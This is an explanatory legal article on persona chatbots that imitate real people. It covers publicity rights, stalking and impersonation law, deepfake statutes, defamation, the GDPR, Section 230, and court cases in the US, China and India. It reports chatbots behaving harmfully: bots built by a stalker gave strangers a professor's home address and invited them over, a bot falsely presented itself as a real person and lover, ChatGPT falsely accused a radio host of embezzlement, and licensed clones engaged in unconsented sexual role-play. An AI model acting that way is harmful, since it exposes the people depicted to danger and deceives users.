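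Adding the singer's voice to the chatbot would not necessarily change how much she could recover by much. Under section 3344, she could recover the creator's profits, and she would only have to prove his revenue of $40,000. If he could prove $15,000 in expenses, she could claim up to $25,000, depending on how much of the profit came from using her name. She could also seek her actual damages, and the court could add punitive damages. The losing side, which could be her, would have to pay the winner's legal fees, and those could easily exceed the profits.

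The voice would matter more for getting the bot removed, because under the NO FAKES Act she could send the site a notice without first going to court. The creator might respond by turning off the voice. She would then have no federal claim over later chats and would again have to rely on her name.

If he also renamed the bot "Lena", the New York claim would probably fail too. Her remaining claim would be under California's common law, where she would have to argue that fans still recognized her and that a court decision about a robot in a wig also applies to text written by a chatbot.

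### Lawsuits so far

No US court appears to have decided whether a chatbot that plays a living celebrity violates the right of publicity, and no public settlement seems to have dealt with that claim. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA said in 2025 that the stars Meta's bots depicted could sue under state law, but none of them appears to have done so. A company can usually end such a dispute by deleting the bot, as Meta did, and a star may not want a public trial about what the bot said.

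The closest court decisions involve other kinds of AI. In 2023 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a claim by Kyland Young, a reality television contestant, against the maker of an app that let users put their own faces on pictures of celebrities. The company argued that this transformed the pictures, but the judge did not accept that argument so early in the case.

Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued Lovo, accusing the company of cloning their voices and selling the clones under invented names. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let their claims under sections 50 and 51 go ahead. The judge decided only that they had stated a claim, not that they had proved it, but the ruling suggests that using a cloned voice can violate those sections even without the person's name.

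The most relevant suit for text is the journalist Julia Angwin's, filed in New York in March 2026 against Superhuman, the company behind the writing tool Grammarly. The tool had offered AI-written editing advice under the names of real writers, including hers, without asking them. The company withdrew the feature after complaints. The feature involved no romance, cloned voice or long conversation, but a ruling on whether a company may sell AI-written text under a living person's name would bear directly on the singer's text bot.

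## What protects someone who is not famous?

James Florence, a computer professional from Plymouth, Massachusetts, stalked women he knew for 16 years, and toward the end he used persona bots as part of the stalking. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), which Florence admitted was true, describes at least three bots of one woman, on two platforms, between about September 2023 and July 2024. He gave the bots her name, picture, and details of her personal and working life. If a stranger asked where she lived, a bot could give her real home address and add, "Why don't you come over?"

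404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform* reports that the woman was a professor. According to an investigator's affidavit, the bots' information also included her date of birth, how she usually dressed, her husband's name and job, and the date her mother died. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, said in *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025) that the bots held sexually explicit conversations with strangers and told them how to find her.

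The bots were a small part of what he did to her. He also put her name, picture or personal details on at least 15 websites, often with faked nude photos, and she received dozens of distressing messages and calls from strangers. Prosecutors did not say how many of those strangers had talked to a bot.

Florence pleaded guilty in April 2025 to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse images. In July a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison and ten years of supervised release. Each stalking count carried up to five years and the images charge up to twenty, according to *Plymouth Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to a Decade Long Cyberstalking Campaign*, an earlier release from the same office. The sentence covers everything he admitted, so it doesn't show how seriously the judge took the bots. Because Florence pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether publishing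 a bot would be stalking on its own.

### Why publicity law helps private people less

The right-of-publicity statutes in California and New York protect anyone's name and likeness, famous or not, but mainly against commercial use. Someone who builds a bot of a former girlfriend or a colleague usually sells nothing. Even on a site that charges for chats, few people subscribe because of a name they have never heard.

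A private person who wins may not recover much. Under California's section 3344, she can claim her actual damages or $750, whichever is greater, but there may be no profits to recover, and she risks having to pay the other side's legal fees if she loses. The ruling in Bette Midler's case protects only widely known voices, so it won't help a private person against a bot that imitates her without naming her. Digital replica laws often cover everyone, famous or not, but only against realistic voices and pictures.

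### What a bot does to the person it depicts

A published bot can send strangers to a woman's door, as Florence evidently intended, and change how she feels around people she already knows. Another of his victims, who had been his friend for almost 20 years, became nervous even in the grocery store after learning of fake accounts in her name, in case someone there believed they had talked to her online. A bot would give her more reason to worry than those accounts did, because it can talk to many people at once, even while its creator is asleep, without him having to write each message.

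Even without a surname, everyone in a student's year may recognize her in a classmate's bot from her first name, her school and a well-known habit. She may still be unable to find the bot's page by searching for those details.

A bot that stays private does not damage the reputation of the person it depicts or bring strangers to her. But the man in the ex-partner case has still given her messages to a company, and he can publish the bot or a screenshot at any time. She may also be distressed if she finds out, even if nobody else has seen the chats.

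It is much harder to say whether private role-play makes a man more likely to bother the real woman. Federal agents found screenshots from Florence's Snapchat account in which his chatbot, My AI, closely resembled the professor in one of her own photos. The chatbot might have strengthened his obsession or only reflected it. Someone else might use such a bot to get over a breakup and leave his ex alone, and one case can't show which is more common.

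### Stalking, harassment and online impersonation

Florence was convicted under section 2261A of the federal criminal code, which has three main requirements. The stalker must intend to harass, intimidate, injure or kill someone, or to watch her for one of those purposes. He must use the internet or a similar service for a course of conduct, which means at least two acts. The conduct must put her in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, cause her substantial emotional distress, or be reasonably expected to cause such distress.

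The law doesn't require a picture, a sale or a famous victim, so it can cover a published bot made entirely of text. Any dispute would probably be about intent. Florence's captions on the pictures made his intent hard to deny. A student who published a flirtatious bot of a classmate could say he meant it as a joke, and a prosecutor would have to prove otherwise.

California Penal Code section 528.5 also makes it a crime to credibly impersonate a real person online, without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone, and it lets the victim sue. An impersonation is credible if another person reasonably believed it or would have. Florence's bots might have met that test even on a site for AI characters, because a stranger who received a real address could reasonably think that the woman was behind the profile. A bot with "fan-made AI" in its greeting probably would not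 meet it.

Neither law is likely to apply to a text-only sexual persona that nobody else sees. If the man takes care that his ex never learns of it, he isn't trying to distress her, and no one is fooled by it. But if he sends her parts of the chats, those messages would be the harassment, and the bot would be evidence of how he wrote them.

### Intimate-image law

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), Congress's main law on sexual deepfakes, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable adult without her consent if the publication harms her or is meant to. The image can be real or a "digital forgery", a computer-made image that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. The act exempts images that are a matter of public concern or that show only what she had chosen to expose in public. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, or three if the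 person shown is under 18. These criminal provisions took effect when the president signed the act on May 19, 2025, according to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog.

The act gave websites and apps another year to set up a way for people to request removal. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of receiving a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty and can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation. It has sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, because they apparently gave people no way to request removal.

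A bot-hosting site probably has to follow these rules, since the act covers services that mainly provide a forum for material from users, and users write most of the characters. Under the act, that material includes messages and games as well as images. But the removal duty applies only to an "intimate visual depiction", which means nudity or sexual conduct that someone can see. It would not cover explicit text, however long, or an ordinary clothed photo on the bot's page, so the site could have to run a removal process and still be free to refuse complaints about either.

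The act also requires publication. If a bot generates a fake nude of a colleague in a private chat and the user shows it to nobody, he probably hasn't published it, so the act doesn't apply.

The DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let people sue over sexual deepfakes, would partly fill that second gap. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), the depicted person could sue anyone who knowingly made such an image without her consent, anyone who requested and received one, and anyone who shared one. She could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Labeling the image as fake would not be a defense. The colleague could therefore sue over a picture that the user had kept to himself, if she learned about it, but she still couldn't sue over text.

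The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on January 13, 2026, but the bill has stalled in the House. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reports that Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her are online, went back to Washington on November 17 to ask for a vote. The campaign group Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before this Congress ends.

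### Defamation, false light and obvious fiction

Defamation law does cover text. In the US, a private person generally has to show that someone made a false statement of fact about her to at least one other person, was at least careless about whether it was true, and harmed her reputation by making it. She has less to prove than the singer, who as a public figure would have to show that the person who made the statement knew it was false or seriously doubted it.

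A defamation claim requires a statement of fact, and a persona's lines may not count as one. In 1982 a federal appeals court threw out a jury award to a former Miss Wyoming over a *Penthouse* story about a Miss Wyoming whose sexual abilities made men levitate. The court reasoned that no reader could take the story for a report of real events. An explicit scene in which a chatbot plays a colleague who turns out to be a vampire is safe from a defamation claim for the same reason.

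But calling something fiction doesn't always defeat the claim. In *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979), a California appeals court upheld a verdict for a psychologist who ran nude group therapy sessions. A novelist had attended one and then written a book about a crude therapist with a different name and appearance. The court found it enough that people who knew the psychologist could recognize him and might believe he behaved that way. A bot that plays a colleague and casually mentions sleeping with the boss to get promoted is closer to that novel than to the story about the levitating beauty queen. The real details that make such a bot dangerous, such as her employer and her husband's name, also strengthen her defamation claim, because they make the rest easier to believe.

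A chatbot's disclaimers weaken a defamation claim. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host, after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. ChatGPT had warned that it could make mistakes, and the journalist had not believed the accusation. Someone suing over a bot's statement therefore needs to show that a person took it seriously, or reasonably could have.

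False light is a claim related to defamation. It covers false portrayals that are offensive but don't necessarily damage the person's reputation. It could apply to a bot that makes a married teacher seem to be in love with her students. But the defendant must have known that the portrayal was false, or disregarded the risk that it was, and must have spread it to the public at large. Several large states, including Texas, Florida and New York, don't recognize the claim. It also fails when the portrayal is obviously fiction, for much the same reason that a defamation claim does.

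A secret persona fails both tests at the first step because no one has read it except the man who wrote the scene, and he knows it isn't true.

### European data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the law most likely to cover a secret text persona, because it doesn't require pictures, publication or loss of reputation. It governs the use of personal data, meaning any information relating to an identifiable person. An ex-partner's old messages qualify, and what a bot makes up about her probably does too. Information about someone's sex life gets extra protection, and a company normally needs that person's explicit consent to use it.

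The regulation exempts a person's "purely personal or household activity". In 2003 the EU's highest court ruled that the same exemption in an earlier law did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her fellow parishioners on a public web page. Its reason was that an unlimited number of people could read the page. A man who publishes a bot of his ex is therefore not exempt, though he probably would be if he kept it to himself. It is unclear whether the exemption would still apply if he shared the bot with three friends.

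The exemption protects only the user. The GDPR's preamble says the law still applies to companies that provide the means for people's personal activities, so his ex may have rights against the company even when she has none against him. Those rights depend largely on whether the company is a "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, or just a "processor", which handles the data on someone else's behalf. A company that trains its models on users' chats uses the data for its own purpose and would struggle to deny being a controller. One that only stores the chats and generates replies could say it is following the user's instructions.

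A controller has to erase data on request if, for example, it has no lawful reason to keep them. It normally has a month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. It can refuse if keeping the data is necessary for freedom of expression. That exception would help a satirist's bot of a politician much more than a sexual bot of a colleague. Deleting a persona is technically easy because the character definition is text. Removing the influence of the messages is much harder if the company has already trained a model on them.

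A ruling from December 2025 suggests how the court might treat a published bot. An ad on a Romanian classifieds site had falsely offered a woman's sexual services, with her photos and phone number. The court treated the ad as information about her sex life even though it was false. It held that the site was a controller too, and should have checked before publication whether the advertiser was the woman herself or had her consent. Florence's bots did much the same thing as that ad, though no European court seems to have applied the ruling to a chatbot.

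Private bots remain hard to act against in practice. People can ask a company what data it holds about them, but a woman imitated by her ex-partner's bot would first have to suspect that it existed and guess which company ran it. The company's records might identify her only as "Anna", in the account of a man she hasn't named in her request. If he runs a downloaded model on his own computer, there is no company to ask, and he is probably exempt from data protection law.

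Americans have fewer rights of this kind. California's privacy law lets people ask a business to delete information it collected from them, but this right doesn't clearly cover messages an ex-boyfriend supplied.

### Denmark's bill on faces and voices

Denmark's government first announced in the summer of 2025 that it wanted to give everyone a right against lifelike imitations. It introduced a bill in October 2026, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The bill would forbid people to share realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without consent. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, wants technology companies to remove illegal deepfakes quickly and hopes the law will take effect at the new year, according to the Danish newspaper B.T., in *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).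 Parliament still had to approve the bill as of October 8, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026).

A private person would not have to show that her face or voice was worth money, which is an advantage over the right of publicity. A bot that spoke in a colleague's cloned voice would be an obvious target if its creator shared it. But the ban covers only sharing, and only imitations of how people look and sound. A secret text persona falls outside it on both counts, and a published text-only persona probably does too.

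### What someone can do after finding a bot

A person who finds a bot of herself should save evidence before she complains, because the site may delete the page. Useful evidence includes the bot's web address, its description, the creator's username and any reply that gives out real information. In Florence's case, the investigator reviewed subscriber information for one of the bots and spoke to a chatbot administrator. This suggests that sites may be able to link a bot to an account even when the page shows only a nickname, and the person depicted can ask the site to preserve those records. If the bot reveals her home address or invites people to visit, she should go to the police at once, since strangers may already have the address.

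Her next step is usually to report the bot under the site's own rules, which may be stricter than the law. The Guardian's *A man stalked a professor for six years* (2025) names CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI among the platforms Florence used. JanitorAI now bans bots of private people, and CrushOn.ai told users in 2024 that it banned real-life images, including images of people they knew.

If there is a sexual image of her, she can also send a removal request under the Take It Down Act. She has to sign it, say where the image is, state in good faith that she did not consent to its publication, and give her contact details. The FTC advises platforms to accept requests from people without accounts and to give each request a tracking number. If the platform doesn't remove the image within 48 hours, she can report it to the FTC, which explains the process in *How to report a platform that doesn't take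 down your intimate images* (2026).

People usually own the copyright in photos they took and messages they wrote, so the ex-partner could send a copyright notice about a public bot that displayed her selfie or quoted her texts at length. Her copyright would not cover new lines that the model wrote in her style.

| Route | Does it cover a published, text-only bot? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the hosting site | Yes, if the site bans bots of private people | Often none |
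| Take It Down request | No, only intimate images | 48 hours |
| GDPR erasure request | Probably | One month, or up to three if complex |
| US copyright notice | Only messages of hers that it copies | "Expeditiously", with no fixed number of hours |
| Police or a lawsuit | Yes, if it amounts to harassment, impersonation or defamation | None |

A woman in Europe who finds and reports a bot on March 1 could have a fake nude removed by March 3 if the site obeys the US act. If the bot is only text and the site ignores her report, the company could legally take until April 1 to answer her erasure request, or until June 1 if it claims the longer period.

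Nobody seems to have measured how long sites take to remove bots of private people. Florence's case gives some idea of how slow the alternatives can be. The police arrested him in September 2024, about a year after the first bot appeared. Twitter refused a request to take down an account that impersonated one of his victims, and it was still visible in February 2025. Even fast removal may come too late. The Romanian site deleted the ad within an hour of the woman's complaint, but other sites had already copied it. When a judge sentenced Florence in July 2025, many of his victims were still getting threatening messages from people who had seen what he posted.

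## Who is responsible when a user supplied the persona?

A user decides whom a persona bot plays, but the company's model writes nearly everything the bot says. If the depicted person complains, the company can blame the user for choosing her, and the user can answer that he never wrote the line she objects to. The user is often anonymous and rarely has much money, so she is usually more likely to get a remedy from the company.

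In the US, a company is well protected against most claims over what a user typed on a bot's page. It is probably not protected against claims over the replies its model generates, though no appeals court seems to have decided this. A Beijing court has held a company liable for a persona its users built, and a Delhi court has temporarily restrained several chatbot sites.

### What Section 230 covers

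Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act is the main reason US websites are rarely held liable for what their users post. The law does not treat a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider." According to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*, to get this protection a company must show that it provides or uses such a service, that the claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and that someone else provided the information.

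Chatbot companies have difficulty meeting the last requirement. The act defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a user and a company can both be providers of the same text. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, by the law professor Eric Goldman (2026), describes a ruling that the data company LiveRamp was itself the provider of the dossiers on people in its marketplace. Goldman objects to the court's idea that a company loses its immunity by "shaping" content, because that idea could apply to almost any site.

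The law strongly favors the site when it comes to the parts of a bot that users write. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit threw out a suit by the actress Christianne Carafano against a dating site where someone had published a fake, sexually suggestive profile of her. People who replied by email received her home address. The site had written the profile questionnaire, but the court held that the user had supplied the answers. A bot-hosting site could make the same argument about the name, picture and character definition that a bot's creator enters.

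### Who wrote the reply?

Unlike the fake profile of Carafano, which stayed as its creator wrote it, a persona bot produces new sentences for every user. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI output, which he described as "content that goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" (GZERO Media, *Section 230 Won't Be a Savior for Generative AI*). Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the section, also thinks it doesn't cover a chatbot's output, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*.

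A company could answer that its model only rearranges words other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defense should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist in any form before the chatbot produced it. It also cites the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who points out that people also rearrange words they have heard, and can still be sued for defamation.

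A better defense for the company is that it only did what the user asked. The user named the singer, described the scene and steered the conversation, and the software handled his request as it would any other. Fortune (2025) reports that some courts have protected companies whose algorithms were "content neutral", and quotes a data-privacy lawyer, Collin Walke, who expects judges to keep interpreting the immunity as broadly as they can. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill clarifying that AI companies are not immune from liability for what their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

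This answer is most convincing when the model repeats something the user supplied. James Florence gave his bots details of the professor's life, and a bot could pass her home address on to strangers. The site could argue that the address was Florence's information and the bot was just his way of publishing it. If the bot had instead invented an affair between the professor and a student, the company could hardly say that Florence had provided the story. Most replies mix the user's facts with the model's inventions. The words "in whole or in part" help the depicted person here, because the company doesn't have to be the only author.

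Courts have started to rule on generative AI, but mostly in cases about advertising. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* discusses two suits against Meta in which a federal court in California found that using AI to improve or rewrite ads might fall outside Section 230. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, brought one of the suits after his likeness appeared in scam ads on Facebook. In a case against X, the same court held that a site keeps its immunity when it uses generative AI only to moderate users' posts.

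A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 immunity may still lose, as happened in *Bouck*, the second suit against Meta. In March 2026, the court refused Meta's Section 230 defense because Meta's AI had allegedly contributed to the ads. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the court later dismissed the case because federal securities law overrode the plaintiffs' claims. A depicted person could also overcome a Section 230 defense and then lose because nobody had used her name commercially.

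In another March ruling, in the Suddeth case, the court accepted Meta's defense because the plaintiffs had focused on how Meta's algorithms amplified content. Under that approach, a site hosting a user's bot of the singer could recommend it to millions of people without losing immunity for the recommendation. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, took a different view in 2024, when it treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech.

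Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) says courts are increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 immunity to generative AI, at least when a company asks a judge to dismiss a case at the start. A ruling against dismissal only lets the case continue, but it gives the company a reason to settle, since it then has to hand over documents and prepare for trial.

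### Does the immunity cover publicity claims?

Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property". If the right of publicity is intellectual property, Section 230 does not stop a singer from suing a hosting site over the name and picture on a bot's page, even though a user put them there. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether state publicity laws qualify.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the publisher of an adult magazine sued companies that provided services to websites using its pictures of models. The Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230's exception for intellectual property claims covers only federal intellectual property. *Third Circuit Says Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Publicity Rights Claims* (Goldman, 2021) explains that the court worried websites would otherwise face varying state laws that they couldn't manage. Since the right of publicity comes from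 state law, a site sued in the Ninth Circuit's territory keeps its immunity from publicity claims.

By contrast, a divided Third Circuit in 2021 revived a claim against Facebook that the district court had dismissed. Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newscaster, had sued under Pennsylvania law after discovering in 2018 that an ad on Facebook for a dating app was using her photograph, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021).

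The majority relied mainly on the statute's wording. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Third Circuit Finds No Section 230 Immunity* notes that the exception doesn't mention federal law, although Congress had expressly distinguished federal from state law elsewhere in the section. The judges also reasoned that state property rights can help markets work, which was one of Congress's aims. Facebook and its supporters had offered no evidence that differing state laws caused problems.

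District courts in New Hampshire and New York had already read the exception this way, as *Analyzing the Circuit Split over CDA Section 230(e)(2)* (2023) records. The New Hampshire case involved a fake profile on an adult dating site that appeared to depict a real woman. The judge allowed her publicity claim against the site's operator to proceed. Her case resembled Carafano's in many ways but had a different outcome.

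The singer may therefore do better by suing outside California. Companies can generally be sued where they are incorporated, and JanitorAI is incorporated in Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit. She would still need a state publicity law that applied to her. In either circuit, the immunity would probably not block a false endorsement claim under federal trademark law or, if Congress passes the NO FAKES Act, a claim under that act over a cloned voice.

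The exception helps private people much less. The professor's strongest claims were about harassment and privacy, which no jurisdiction treats as intellectual property. Someone in her position would have to argue that the company helped create the replies.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had become deeply attached to a bot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. The character is fictional, but the case shows how a US judge dealt with a company's responsibility for role-play.

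When the developer asked the court to dismiss the suit, it argued that the First Amendment protected the bots' output. It did not rely on Section 230. Judge Anne Conway was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage. *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide of Son* (Brittain, 2025) quotes her as saying that the companies "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" are speech.

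But Conway left part of the free speech defense open. She let the developer assert its users' right to receive the "speech" of chatbots, the Free Speech Center reports. A company defending a bot of the singer could make the same argument on behalf of her fans.

This version of the defense also avoids a conflict with Section 230, because a company that relies on the user's right to receive the replies doesn't have to say whose speech they are. If the company says the replies are its own protected speech, it can't easily claim that they are information from somebody else. If it says the user is the real author, it may keep a chance of immunity, but it then has to explain why it should be able to sell the user a celebrity's name to use in a story.

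Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the judge also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" in it. Garcia alleged that the app misrepresented itself as a real person and even a lover. A user harmed by the false-identity bot could similarly argue that a safe design would have stopped the bot from insisting it was the singer.

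The singer could make little use of this ruling. She objects to the role the bot plays, which is probably one of the ideas or expressions the judge excluded. Product liability law also exists mainly to compensate people injured by a product, and the singer may never have opened the app.

Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. According to Futurism, however, she allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI's developer, its two founders and Google, which had allegedly helped to develop the technology. A company that helps develop a chatbot may therefore face such claims even if another company runs the site.

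Free speech advocates criticized the decision. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* called the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the result unfortunate. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warned that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope. Defendants normally can't appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a case immediately, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The ruling does not bind other courts.

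### The "AI companion" case in Beijing

The Beijing Internet Court has dealt much more directly with a persona that users supplied. Its *Top Ten Typical Cases in Five Categories* describes a case about a mobile app for personal accounting. Users could create an "AI companion", give it a name and profile picture, and choose its relationship to them, such as boyfriend, brother or mother. Many users chose a well-known television host and uploaded large numbers of his photos without his consent.

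The company's software grouped these companions by identity and recommended the host to other users. The company also provided a "training" feature that let users upload phrases, photos and animated pictures that suited the character. Some users helped review the uploads, and software sorted them into a collection for that character. During a conversation, the app chose material from the collection to suit the topic and the host's supposed personality. It could send users pictures of him and what China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* translates as "sultry phrases".

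The host sued, claiming the company had violated his rights to his name and likeness and his general personality rights, which protect personal dignity and freedom. The company replied that users had done everything he complained about, since they had named the character, uploaded the photos and trained it. It added that its user agreement forbade them to violate other people's rights and that it had deleted the companion after he complained.

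The court rejected this defense. It found that the company's rules and algorithms had encouraged and organized users to make the infringing material, and had directly determined how the app's central feature worked. The company was therefore a content provider rather than a neutral technology provider. The judges added that a developer is more likely than an ordinary user to be able to get permission to use someone's identity commercially.

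The court also held that the host's rights extended to the virtual version of him. Users could easily feel that they were really talking to him, and the court treated this as a separate violation of his dignity and freedom. The company had to apologize and pay 203,000 yuan (a little under $30,000) for his financial losses, expenses and distress. It appealed, then withdrew the appeal.

China's Supreme People's Court selected the decision as a "typical case", which guides lower courts but is not binding precedent. The reasoning fits modern bot-hosting sites well. The accounting app mostly chose among lines users had uploaded, while a language model writes new ones, so a company running one contributes more of the wording. Hosting sites also typically sort, rank and recommend their characters. Doing so counted against the company in Beijing, but a US site may be immune from liability for it.

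Chinese courts do not hold companies responsible for everything a chatbot writes. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026) reports on a man surnamed Liang who asked an AI application about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the application promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that an AI can't make a legally binding declaration and that the promise didn't count as the company's own. If a bot of the singer promised to marry a subscriber, the promise would presumably not bind the company either, but the singer could still object to the use of her name.

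Users can be liable too. China IP Law Update describes a suit between two members of a photography chat group. A man surnamed Sun used AI to turn a woman's profile photo into a cartoon of her scantily clad and posted it to the group. He later sent her more such pictures privately. The court found that the group post violated her rights to her likeness and reputation, and that the private messages violated her dignity. Sun sent the pictures to someone else in both cases, so the ruling doesn't settle whether he would have been liable if he had kept them to himself.

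A court may also order only some of the companies in a chain to pay damages. In a case about a voice actor, one company sent his recordings to a software firm, which cloned his voice without his consent. A third company offered the clone on its platform through a software connection. The court ordered the first two companies to pay damages but ordered the platform company only to apologize, because it found that company was not at fault. A model provider that knew nothing about a particular persona might argue that it was not at fault either.

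### Interim orders in Delhi

Indian film actors have obtained the clearest orders against chatbots of living people, but judges issued them quickly and provisionally. In the Delhi High Court's *Jaikishan Kakubhai Saraf alias Jackie Shroff v. The Peppy Store* (2024), Shroff sued more than a dozen businesses and creators over merchandise, videos and other uses of his identity. One defendant ran a platform hosting an unlicensed chatbot that, in the judge's words, "responds as the Plaintiff would". The judge took the preliminary view that this violated Shroff's personality rights and barred the platform from using such a bot commercially until the next hearing.

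The judge wrote only a few sentences about the chatbot and much more about a YouTube video that added sunglasses, a gold chain and the caption "Thug Life" to Shroff's interviews. He refused to restrain the video without hearing from its creator, because a restraint might discourage free expression. A bot that satirized Shroff might have received similar treatment, but nobody appears to have argued that this bot was satire.

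In September 2025 the same court granted Aishwarya Rai Bachchan an interim order against unauthorized uses of her identity, including AI-generated content. NDTV's *Aishwarya Rai Bachchan Gets High Court Relief Over Personality Rights* reports that the court gave Google and other defendants 72 hours to take down the material. In March 2026 Justice Jyoti Singh cited that order and Shroff's when she barred Character.AI's developer and other companies from using the actor Sonakshi Sinha's identity. According to Verdictum's *Delhi High Court Restrains Use Of Sonakshi Sinha's Persona Via AI*, Sinha complained that users could talk to bots as if they were her and generate obscene material.

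Singh later restrained JanitorAI in the Delhi High Court's *Khushi Kapoor v. Ashok Kumar/John Doe* (2026). Kapoor, another film actor, complained of customizable bots that imitated her and produced obscene replies. Singh ordered two government bodies to have internet providers take down two JanitorAI addresses within 36 hours. One was a character page, and the other appears to be a single chat. JanitorAI's own rules allow bots of widely recognized celebrities, so the court may have restrained something the site considers acceptable.

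These orders are weak evidence of who is ultimately responsible. The court issued them before a full hearing, and the records of Shroff's and Kapoor's cases list no lawyer for the chatbot companies. Neither order discusses whether users built the bots or whether that should matter. In Kapoor's case, Singh discusses posters, pornography and stock photographs but doesn't separately explain why JanitorAI is liable. The next hearing in that case is due on December 18, 2026.

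### Published bots, private prompts and company-made bots

The company's responsibility depends largely on how much of the persona it supplied. The table compares three ways a chatbot could come to play the same singer without her consent.

| | Company-made bot | Bot a user published | User's private prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the singer | The company | The bot's creator | The user |
| What the company adds | Everything | The replies, and often rankings and recommendations | The replies |
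| Section 230 for the bot's page | None, since no outsider supplied it | Strong, except for publicity claims in some courts | No page |
| Section 230 for the replies | None | Probably none, unless they only repeat what the creator wrote | Probably none, unless they only repeat what the user wrote |
| The Beijing court's reasoning | Company liable | Company liable if it organizes and promotes such bots | Unclear |

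When a Meta employee built "parody" Taylor Swift bots, Meta had no outside user to blame. An employer is generally responsible for what its staff do as part of their jobs, even if they call it product testing. Meta might still have a parody defense, but it couldn't claim it merely hosted someone else's idea.

The legal effect of a company's response to a complaint about a published bot varies by country. US courts have long held that a site keeps its Section 230 immunity for a user's words even if it ignores a notice about them. In China, the Beijing company lost its case even though it deleted the host's companion after he gave notice. A site that hosts bots for users in both countries would be wise to remove the singer's bot promptly, and it would also have to stop recommending others like it.

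A company is least involved in choosing the persona when a user supplies it in a private prompt. A general-purpose assistant does not group its users' romantic personas by celebrity or suggest the singer to anyone, so the Beijing court's main reasons for liability do not apply. Zhao Qi, a judge on that court, told China Daily (2026) that the difference between personal use and public distribution is "crucial". She was talking about face-swapping, but the same difference would matter for a chat that only one person reads.

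In the US, the company behind the assistant may have no immunity for the romantic messages it generates in the singer's name. Its stronger defense is that the singer probably has no claim while the chat stays private. If the user later posts the messages as genuine, she can sue him for publishing them. No court seems to have decided whether she could also sue the company for generating them.

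## Does the person's permission settle the matter?

Someone who licenses a clone of herself has agreed to be imitated, but only for certain uses, and a language model can go beyond them because it can produce almost any conversation. An influencer's clone and Meta chatbots with copies of several actors' voices engaged in sexual role-play that the people they imitated had apparently not agreed to.

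### CarynAI

In May 2023, Caryn Marjorie, a 23-year-old Snapchat influencer, released CarynAI, a "virtual girlfriend" chatbot based on herself. She and the company Forever Voices built it from 2,000 hours of her YouTube videos and OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Fans paid $1 a minute to exchange text or voice messages with it on Telegram. *The $1-a-minute ‘virtual girlfriend’ bot has seen a surge in users* (Sternlicht, 2023) reports that 1,000 users spent $71,610 in the first week of testing, an average of about 72 minutes each.

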